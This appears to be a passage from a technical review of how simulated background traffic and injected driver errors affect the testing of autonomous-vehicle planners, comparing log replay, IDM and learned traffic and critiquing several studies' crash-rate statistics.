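nuPlan tells the planner where every road user is. In AETHER, which renders what the car's sensors would detect, Li and colleagues tested four planners that rely on camera images, one of which also used lidar. They ran each planner in 55 recorded scenes, three times per scene with slightly different starting conditions, for up to 12 seconds at a time.

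Under log replay, 39% to 47% of episodes ended in a collision, depending on the planner. Most of these were not the planner's fault under AETHER's rules, which put the ego vehicle at fault unless it is stationary or a faster vehicle hits it from behind. Of the collisions that were not its fault, 98% were rear-end collisions, typically with a replayed car running into a slower ego vehicle. The ego vehicle had recently braked harder than 4 m/s² in only 6% of them, so abrupt braking explains few of these collisions.

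These collisions are artefacts, because no real car gets hit from behind so often. The 656 episodes that Li and colleagues could compare between the two kinds of traffic total at most 2.2 hours of driving, and 195 of them included a collision that was not the planner's fault.

With reactive traffic, only 9 such episodes remained. At-fault collisions increased for all four planners, by 3 to 11 episodes each. Li and colleagues therefore say in their summary that log replay undercounts the collisions a planner causes. The evidence is weak, because the overall increase was 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 10. The planners ranked in the same order in both kinds of traffic, although planners with adjacent ranks were too close to separate reliably.

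Because AETHER's reactive cars brake according to the IDM, the experiment doesn't compare the IDM with learned traffic. But Li and colleagues' changes to the IDM illustrate some of its limits. Two recorded cars ignore each other when both are running on schedule, because the IDM would otherwise make them keep longer gaps than the real drivers did. A car also brakes for another vehicle once the sideways clearance between that vehicle and the car's path falls below 0.4 metres, so it can react before a merging car is fully in its lane.

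In a separate test on 20 of the scenes, Li and colleagues replaced the recorded cars with three plain IDM cars with a desired speed of 10 m/s. This changed the collision outcome in 52% of episodes for the planner UniAD and 45% for the planner TransFuser. Repeating the test with the original traffic changed only 5% or 6% of outcomes. Switching off the software that repairs flaws in the rendered camera images changed 10% to 15%, so replacing the traffic had a much larger effect than reducing image quality.

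The change also raised UniAD's score, but it left less traffic, because AETHER normally adds vehicles when fewer than five moving ones are near the ego vehicle. Li and colleagues therefore treat the result only as a bound on the effect of the driving rule.

The planners also performed badly. In reactive traffic they had 139 at-fault collisions, about one per minute of driving. More than a third of these happened after the ego vehicle had strayed so far from the recorded drive that Li and colleagues no longer trusted the simulated images. A better planner would probably stay closer to the human's drive, so log replay would produce fewer false collisions.

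### Which traffic is closer to the road?

Learned traffic resembles the recordings more closely than IDM traffic does. According to Hagedorn and colleagues, SMART's cars were on average 0.75 metres from their recorded positions over eight seconds, compared with 9.6 metres for IDM cars. On the Waymo contest's combined measure of realism, SMART scored 0.76 and the IDM 0.62. The two scored the same on speed and acceleration, but SMART scored higher on interaction and position relative to the road. SMART's realism scores come from a version trained on Waymo's data, not the one that Hagedorn and colleagues put into nuPlan.

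*nuPlan-R* compared several kinds of traffic over eight seconds, with the Diffusion Planner driving the ego vehicle:

| Measure | Log replay | IDM | nuPlan-R traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of movement (higher is more varied) | 0.988 | 0.841 | 0.987 |
| Vehicles leaving the drivable area | 4.4% | 0% | 4.8% |
| Collisions between background vehicles | 0.40% | 0.17% | 0.44% |
| Collisions with the ego vehicle | 1.5% | 2.3% | 1.5% |

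The IDM cars were unrealistically orderly, never leaving the drivable area and rarely hitting each other. But they collided with the ego vehicle more often than cars that replayed the recording did. This is probably because the ego vehicle often approaches from the side, where the IDM's crash-free guarantee doesn't apply.

nuPlan-R's traffic matches log replay almost perfectly on these measures, partly because many of its cars are replaying the log. The same kind of model without that mixture still came closer than the IDM to the recorded times to collision, so the learned driving contributes something of its own. The collision figures are a poor guide to real crashes in any case. The recorded vehicles themselves "collide" at a rate of 0.40%, far too often for real traffic, so most of these collisions are probably errors in the measured size or position of vehicles.

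All these measures score traffic on how closely it resembles the recording, but a tester needs reactive traffic for the moments when the planner does something the recorded human didn't. The recording can't show how the van's driver would have responded if the car on the slip road had merged more slowly. A model can therefore reproduce recorded traffic very well and still respond wrongly to an unusual planner, and a tester could hardly tell from similarity scores.

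None of these comparisons includes a direct test, which would run several planners on real roads or a test track and check which simulated traffic ranks them in the same order. Until someone does this, a planner's lead is more convincing if it holds in log replay, IDM traffic and learned traffic than if it appears in only one of them. CaRL's narrow lead on Val14 roughly holds in all three.

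## Whether simulated mistakes can reproduce real crash rates

Making simulated drivers crash is easy, but matching the rate at which people crash is much harder. Two research groups have come close, one by adding random deviations to each car's acceleration and the other by making drivers briefly ignore a neighbouring vehicle. The first result rests on only about four simulated crashes, and the second group seems to have adjusted its drivers until they matched real crash statistics. Neither result shows that a simulation can predict a crash rate nobody has measured.

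### Too few crashes to learn from

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Michigan crash data from 2016 to 2021 as a benchmark. Drivers in those data had about 3.00 crashes per million miles, so someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would crash about once in 28 years.

Recordings of ordinary traffic are far too short to show such a rate. The highD drone recordings of German motorways cover about 28,000 miles of driving, which at Michigan's rate would contain 0.08 crashes on average. Finding none tells a modeller very little. If the true rate is r crashes per mile, then for m miles

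chance of no crash = e^(−rm)

The chance of recording no crashes falls to 5% when the expected number of crashes, rm, is 3. At the usual 95% confidence, 28,000 crash-free miles therefore rule out only rates above about 107 crashes per million miles. Simulated drivers could crash 30 times as often as real drivers and still be consistent with the recordings.

Measuring a crash rate takes more miles of driving than setting a limit on it. The random error in a count of N crashes is about √N, so estimating a rate to within 20% takes roughly 100 crashes, or 33 million miles at Michigan's rate. A fast simulator can cover that distance, but no public set of detailed recordings covers close to that many miles.

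Modellers therefore have to fit their simulated drivers to everyday behaviour and assume that rare mistakes follow the same pattern. Two models may match everyday driving about equally well and still differ a thousandfold in how often their drivers do something extreme.

### Slow reactions and lapses of attention

One way to make the IDM more human is to slow its reactions. In *Formation and Investigation of Cooperative Platooning at the Early Stage*, Mu, Avedisov and colleagues (2025) gave IDM drivers a reaction time of 0.9 seconds and added errors in judging gaps and speed differences, equal in size to those in the Human Driver Model. Of the several reaction times they tested on 100 pairs of cars recorded on a Californian motorway, 0.9 seconds fit the data best.

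When the time to collision falls below 3.6 seconds, these drivers brake at 8 m/s² with no reaction time, which no human could do. If the car ahead holds its speed and the follower is closing at 10 m/s, this emergency rule takes over at a gap of 36 metres, and the follower needs only about 6 metres of that gap to match the lead car's speed. The two cars would collide only if the closing speed exceeded 57.6 m/s (207 km/h).

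Mu and colleagues added the rule because long delays can cause collisions and make the driving unrealistically aggressive. The rule is reasonable in their study, which measured comfort, fuel use and how well automated cars form platoons, but it removes the human weakness that a crash study has to reproduce. A modeller could weaken the rule until crashes appeared, but couldn't tell from recordings of everyday traffic how far to weaken it.

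*On the number of freeway lanes and its positive or negative effect* changes the IDM and MOBIL so that crashes do happen, instead of counting near misses as many safety studies do. The study caps braking at 9 m/s² and multiplies the IDM's desired gap by 1 − R, where R is a risk factor between 0 and 1. In each run, one car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rest of the set-up depends on the type of crash:

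- For following too closely, R is 0.7. A driver travelling at 53.5 km/h then wants a gap of about 7 metres instead of 24.
- For inattention, R is 0.2, and the driver behind the braking car takes half a second to notice.
- For unsafe lane changes, the driver behind the braking car moves over without applying MOBIL's safety criterion.

In Texas, these three types of crash occur 0.09, 0.36 and 0.18 times per million kilometres. Simulating them at their real frequency would take too much computing power, so the study exaggerates the risk and reports only how crash frequency changes as lanes are added. Inattention crashes became less common with every added lane, with the largest drop between two lanes and three. As lanes were added, crashes from following too closely became less common on roads with one hard shoulder or none, but more common on roads with two hard shoulders.

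Even these comparisons are uncertain. Each run contains one braking car however wide the road is, so the study compares crashes per emergency rather than per mile. The starting positions also affect the results, because the program places cars at random, sometimes only 2 metres apart, and starts them all at the same speed. At 53.5 km/h, an inattentive driver covers 7.4 metres in half a second. If the gap is shorter than that and both cars brake equally hard, they collide unless the driver changes lane. Some of the crashes therefore result from where the program put the cars rather than from how drivers choose their gaps. According to the study, nobody has calibrated its model against real crashes.

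Astarita and Giofré (2019), in *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation*, add lapses of attention to traffic that a simulator has already produced. Once a second, for every vehicle, their program works out what would happen if its driver became a "zombie" who held the same speed for a set time, between one and seven seconds, and ignored everything else. It tries three directions: straight ahead, 15 degrees to the left and 15 degrees to the right. The other vehicles keep to their simulated paths without reacting. If two vehicles overlap, the program calculates the energy they absorb:

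energy = ½ × m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂) × (difference in velocity)²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses. Two 1,000 kg cars with a velocity difference of 10 m/s absorb 25,000 joules, and doubling the difference quadruples the energy. The total over all the simulated crashes is the road's danger score.

This method can detect dangers that don't show up in near-miss counts. On a two-way coastal road in Italy, standard software found no conflicts with or without a bend, because the paths of oncoming cars never crossed. With zombie drivers, the danger score was 30% higher for the road with the bend. In a comparison of three junction layouts, the one without signals scored worst, followed by a roundabout and then traffic lights. The ranking was the same with traffic from either of two simulators. The cars in the junction study followed Gipps's model or another rule, not the IDM, but the method needs only trajectories,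 so it would work with IDM traffic too.

A third test is less convincing. Astarita and Giofré say their scores for two toll-plaza layouts agree with crash data from Florida, where plazas with the automatic lanes on the main carriageway were safer. But their table gives that layout a danger score 10% to 20% higher than the other. Either they swapped the labels or the method ranked the two layouts in the wrong order.

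The danger score also isn't a crash rate, because the simulation gives every driver a lapse every second. Astarita and Giofré leave scaling the score to real error rates for later work. If 2% of three-second lapses ended in a crash, one such lapse every 6,700 miles would produce three crashes per million miles. Real drivers probably look away much more often than that, but they tend to do it when the road ahead is clear, and the people around them brake or swerve. To turn the score into a rate, a modeller would need data on how often drivers lapse, for how long and in what traffic.

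### Random deviations with heavy tails

Another approach is to measure how unpredictable drivers are and add the same amount of randomness to simulated ones. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, argue that earlier attempts produced too few crashes because they used the wrong distribution, usually a Gaussian, in which large deviations are extremely rare.

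They trained a neural network to predict a car's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead from the previous 2.4 seconds. For human drivers, the network also takes account of up to eight surrounding vehicles. It predicts an average acceleration and a spread (the standard deviation), and Chen and colleagues express each prediction error in units of that spread:

deviation = (actual acceleration − predicted acceleration) / predicted spread

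They found that the sizes of these deviations closely follow a *shifted power law*:

chance that a deviation exceeds x in either direction = (1 + x/a)^(1/k)

The positive number a sets the scale. The negative number k sets how slowly the chance falls for larger deviations, and values further below zero make extreme deviations more common. The "shift" is the 1 inside the brackets, which makes the chance exactly 100% when x is zero. When Chen and colleagues fixed a at 5, k averaged about −0.21 for human drivers and was almost the same for automated cars. With those values, the two distributions compare as follows:

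| Deviation larger than | Gaussian | Shifted power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.00006% | 3.7% |
| 10 | practically never | 0.5% |

The recordings came from the United States, Europe and China. On average across them, deviations larger than 5 were about 71,000 times as common as the Gaussian predicts, but 0.88 times as common as the power law predicts when both a and k were fitted to each data set.

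The factor of 71,000 makes drivers seem more erratic than they are. A Gaussian has so few values beyond five standard deviations that 71,000 times as many is only about 4%. In one set of recordings, from Toyota Corollas with adaptive cruise control, the ratio was 527,000, which means that 30% of deviations were larger than five predicted standard deviations. No distribution can have more than 4% of its values five or more standard deviations from its average, so the network must have predicted too small a spread, at least for those cars.

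A Gaussian with the correct spread would fit the recordings much better. If the true spread were twice the predicted one, a Gaussian would put 1.2% of deviations beyond the same point, about a third of the average share in the recordings. The comparison also favoured the power law because it had two adjustable parameters for each data set and the Gaussian had none. Drivers' deviations probably have heavier tails than a Gaussian, but by much less than a factor of 71,000.

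Chen and colleagues then used the network to drive every car in a simulation, drawing a random deviation for each car at every step. With Gaussian deviations, drivers modelled on the highD recordings had no crashes in 35.3 million miles. With power-law deviations, they had 3.1 crashes per million miles, compared with a real rate of about 2. Simulated automated cars, modelled on Waymo's recordings, had 1.3 crashes per million miles with power-law deviations, compared with a real range of 0.6 to 1.0.

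These results are impressive because the team fitted the power law only to accelerations and did not adjust it to crash statistics. They come closer to a genuine prediction than any other method in this section. However, they rest on very few crashes. The team tested the difference between the simulated and real rates with the statistic

z = (simulated rate − real rate) / √(real rate / miles simulated)

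and reported a z of 0.88 for human drivers. Solving for the distance gives about 1.3 million miles, which at 3.1 crashes per million means about four crashes. Chance alone could produce four crashes if the model's true rate were anywhere from about 1 to 8 per million miles. The team's finding that about 80% of the crashes were rear-end collisions rests on the same handful. By the same calculation, the figure for automated cars comes from about eight crashes, too few to support the claim that they crashed significantly less often than the human drivers.

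The real rate is also a poor match for the simulated road because it comes from US national statistics, which include city streets and junctions, while the simulated human drivers were on German motorways. Motorways usually have fewer crashes per mile, so a realistic simulation should probably have produced a rate below the national figure. Police statistics also leave out many minor collisions that a simulator would count.

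The simulated crashes may also happen for the wrong reasons. The program draws a new random deviation every 0.2 seconds, but a distracted driver makes the same mistake for several seconds. Braking 5 m/s² too hard for 0.2 seconds changes a car's speed by only 1 m/s, so a simulated crash probably requires either one very large deviation or an unlucky run of smaller ones. A planner could learn to watch for a driver who is drifting out of lane, but it could hardly anticipate a random deviation.

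### Adjusting errors until the crashes match

Liu and colleagues start from mistakes that resemble inattention, using a method explained in their companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They first model ordinary driving from recordings. Then, at each time step, every simulated driver has a small chance of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The driver may then cut in on the ignored vehicle or turn across its path.

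The chance of each error is unknown, so the team works backwards from crash statistics. They give each type of error i a starting probability and multiply it by an adjustable factor, Iᵢ. The simulated frequency of crash type k is then

simulated frequency of crash type k = sum over all errors i of (Aₖᵢ × Iᵢ)

where Aₖᵢ is the contribution of error i to crash type k. The program chooses the factors that minimise the total difference between the simulated and real frequencies.

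Suppose in a trial run, ignoring the car ahead causes 0.5 rear-end crashes per million miles and ignoring a car alongside causes 0.6 sideswipes. If the real figures are 0.9 and 0.36, the program multiplies the first error's probability by 1.8 and the second's by 0.6. This correction is accurate only if doubling an error's probability doubles the crashes it causes, which holds only for small changes. The team therefore keeps each factor between 0.5 and 2, reruns the simulation, and repeats the adjustment until the simulated crash rates match the real ones.

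The resulting drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan, and the mix of crash types was close to that in Ann Arbor. Liu and colleagues say that the match in crash rates confirms the simulation's fidelity. The match is not strong evidence of that, because the fitting procedure is designed to make simulated crashes match real ones. If the fitting targeted the number of crashes of each type per mile, the total rate had to match as well.

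Liu and colleagues don't make clear whether they fitted the absolute numbers or only each type's share of all crashes. If they fitted only the shares, the overall rate is a more meaningful result, though it still depends on the choice of starting probabilities. The close match suggests they fitted the absolute numbers. The simulated road is Mcity, a University of Michigan test site with six signalised junctions and three roundabouts, and there is no particular reason why its crash rate should come within 3% of the average for a whole state.

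Fitting a simulator to real crash rates is acceptable in itself. Chen and colleagues object that an earlier simulator from Liu's group reached a realistic crash rate only after the developers rescaled its collisions by several orders of magnitude. Adjusting how often simulated drivers make mistakes is better, because each crash then results from something a driver did. But a fitted rate becomes a prediction only when it is compared with data not used in the fitting. Researchers could fit the errors to crashes in one city and predict the rate in another, or predict how crashes changed after engineers rebuilt a junction as a roundabout.

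A fitted crash rate also doesn't determine how often drivers make mistakes, which matters greatly when testing a planner. If the people around human drivers made 10 dangerous mistakes per million miles, and the human drivers crashed after 30% of them, they would have three crashes per million miles. They would have the same rate if there were 100 mistakes and they crashed after only 3%. Crash statistics can't distinguish these two cases, but a planner that never took evasive action would have 10 crashes per million miles in the first and 100 in the second.

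The kinds of mistake matter too. Liu and colleagues list recognition errors as the largest group, along with bad decisions (33% of crashes), poor control of the car (11%) and sleep (7%). Having simulated drivers ignore a neighbour represents recognition errors well, but is a less natural way to represent drivers who see everything and drive too fast. The fitting can still compensate for the missing speeders by making other drivers ignore their neighbours more often.

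### Staged danger

Developers can look for a planner's weaknesses without waiting for simulated drivers to make mistakes. *DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, trained a planner by trial and error in scenes from nuPlan's recordings. Most background cars followed an approximation of the IDM, but a few could switch to a rule that makes the car in front brake. This braking gave the planner practice with emergencies that IDM traffic alone rarely produces.

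For use on real roads, the team switched to training in which the planner also drives some of the background cars. *DriveZero* says this is because rule-based and replayed traffic doesn't respond to the ego vehicle as real drivers do. The change may make the interactions more natural, but it doesn't add human error, since the planner in the background cars is also learning to avoid crashes.

In training, the right number of braking cars is whatever teaches the planner most. In a safety estimate, the number has to match reality, because

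crash rate = sum over all situations of (how often the situation occurs per mile × share that end in a crash)

A staged test measures only the second factor. Liu and colleagues ran such tests on Autoware, an open-source automated-driving system, in 14 types of situation. They used recordings of human driving to judge how hard each case was, left out the trivial and impossible ones, and sampled the riskiest most often. Autoware passed six of the 14 types. It had no collisions when another car cut in, but when a pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk, it hit them in 79% of runs.

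Crashing in 79% of these encounters is a serious weakness, but the effect on the car's overall crash rate depends on how often it meets such pedestrians. The car would have 79 of these crashes per million miles if it met one such pedestrian every 10,000 miles, but 0.08 if it met one every 10 million miles.

Parashar and Fan built their scenarios from crash records, but those records don't show how often each situation occurs. Like the "human error" percentages, they leave out the times when the same situation ended harmlessly, which a new planner would also encounter.

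A simulator can combine staged danger with a crash rate if it keeps track of how unlikely each danger was. Liu and colleagues do this with *importance sampling*. At each moment, the program looks for the background vehicle most likely to cause a crash with the ego vehicle and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more probable. It then gives every run a weight:

weight = probability of the run in normal traffic / probability of the run in the altered traffic

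For example, suppose a driver would normally run a particular red light one time in a million, and the program raises this to one time in a hundred. Each resulting crash then counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash. The weighted average is the same as in a very long run of normal simulated traffic, but takes far fewer simulated miles to calculate.

Using this method, Liu and colleagues drove Autoware for about 3,500 laps of the simulated Mcity. They gave it the exact positions of other road users, so the test covered its decisions but not its sensors. They estimated its crash rate at 3,010 per million miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. In one recurring failure, a car forced its way into a roundabout where Autoware had the right of way, and Autoware didn't slow down until the car was in its path. Background drivers who always give way would not have exposed this problem.

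Importance sampling saves computing time, but it does not correct the simulated drivers' behavior. If they force their way into roundabouts ten times as often as real drivers do, the estimate for this type of crash will be ten times too high. An error of that size would hardly matter for Autoware, which would still crash about 100 times as often as people, but it could affect whether a planner with a crash rate close to a human driver's appears safer or more dangerous than a person.
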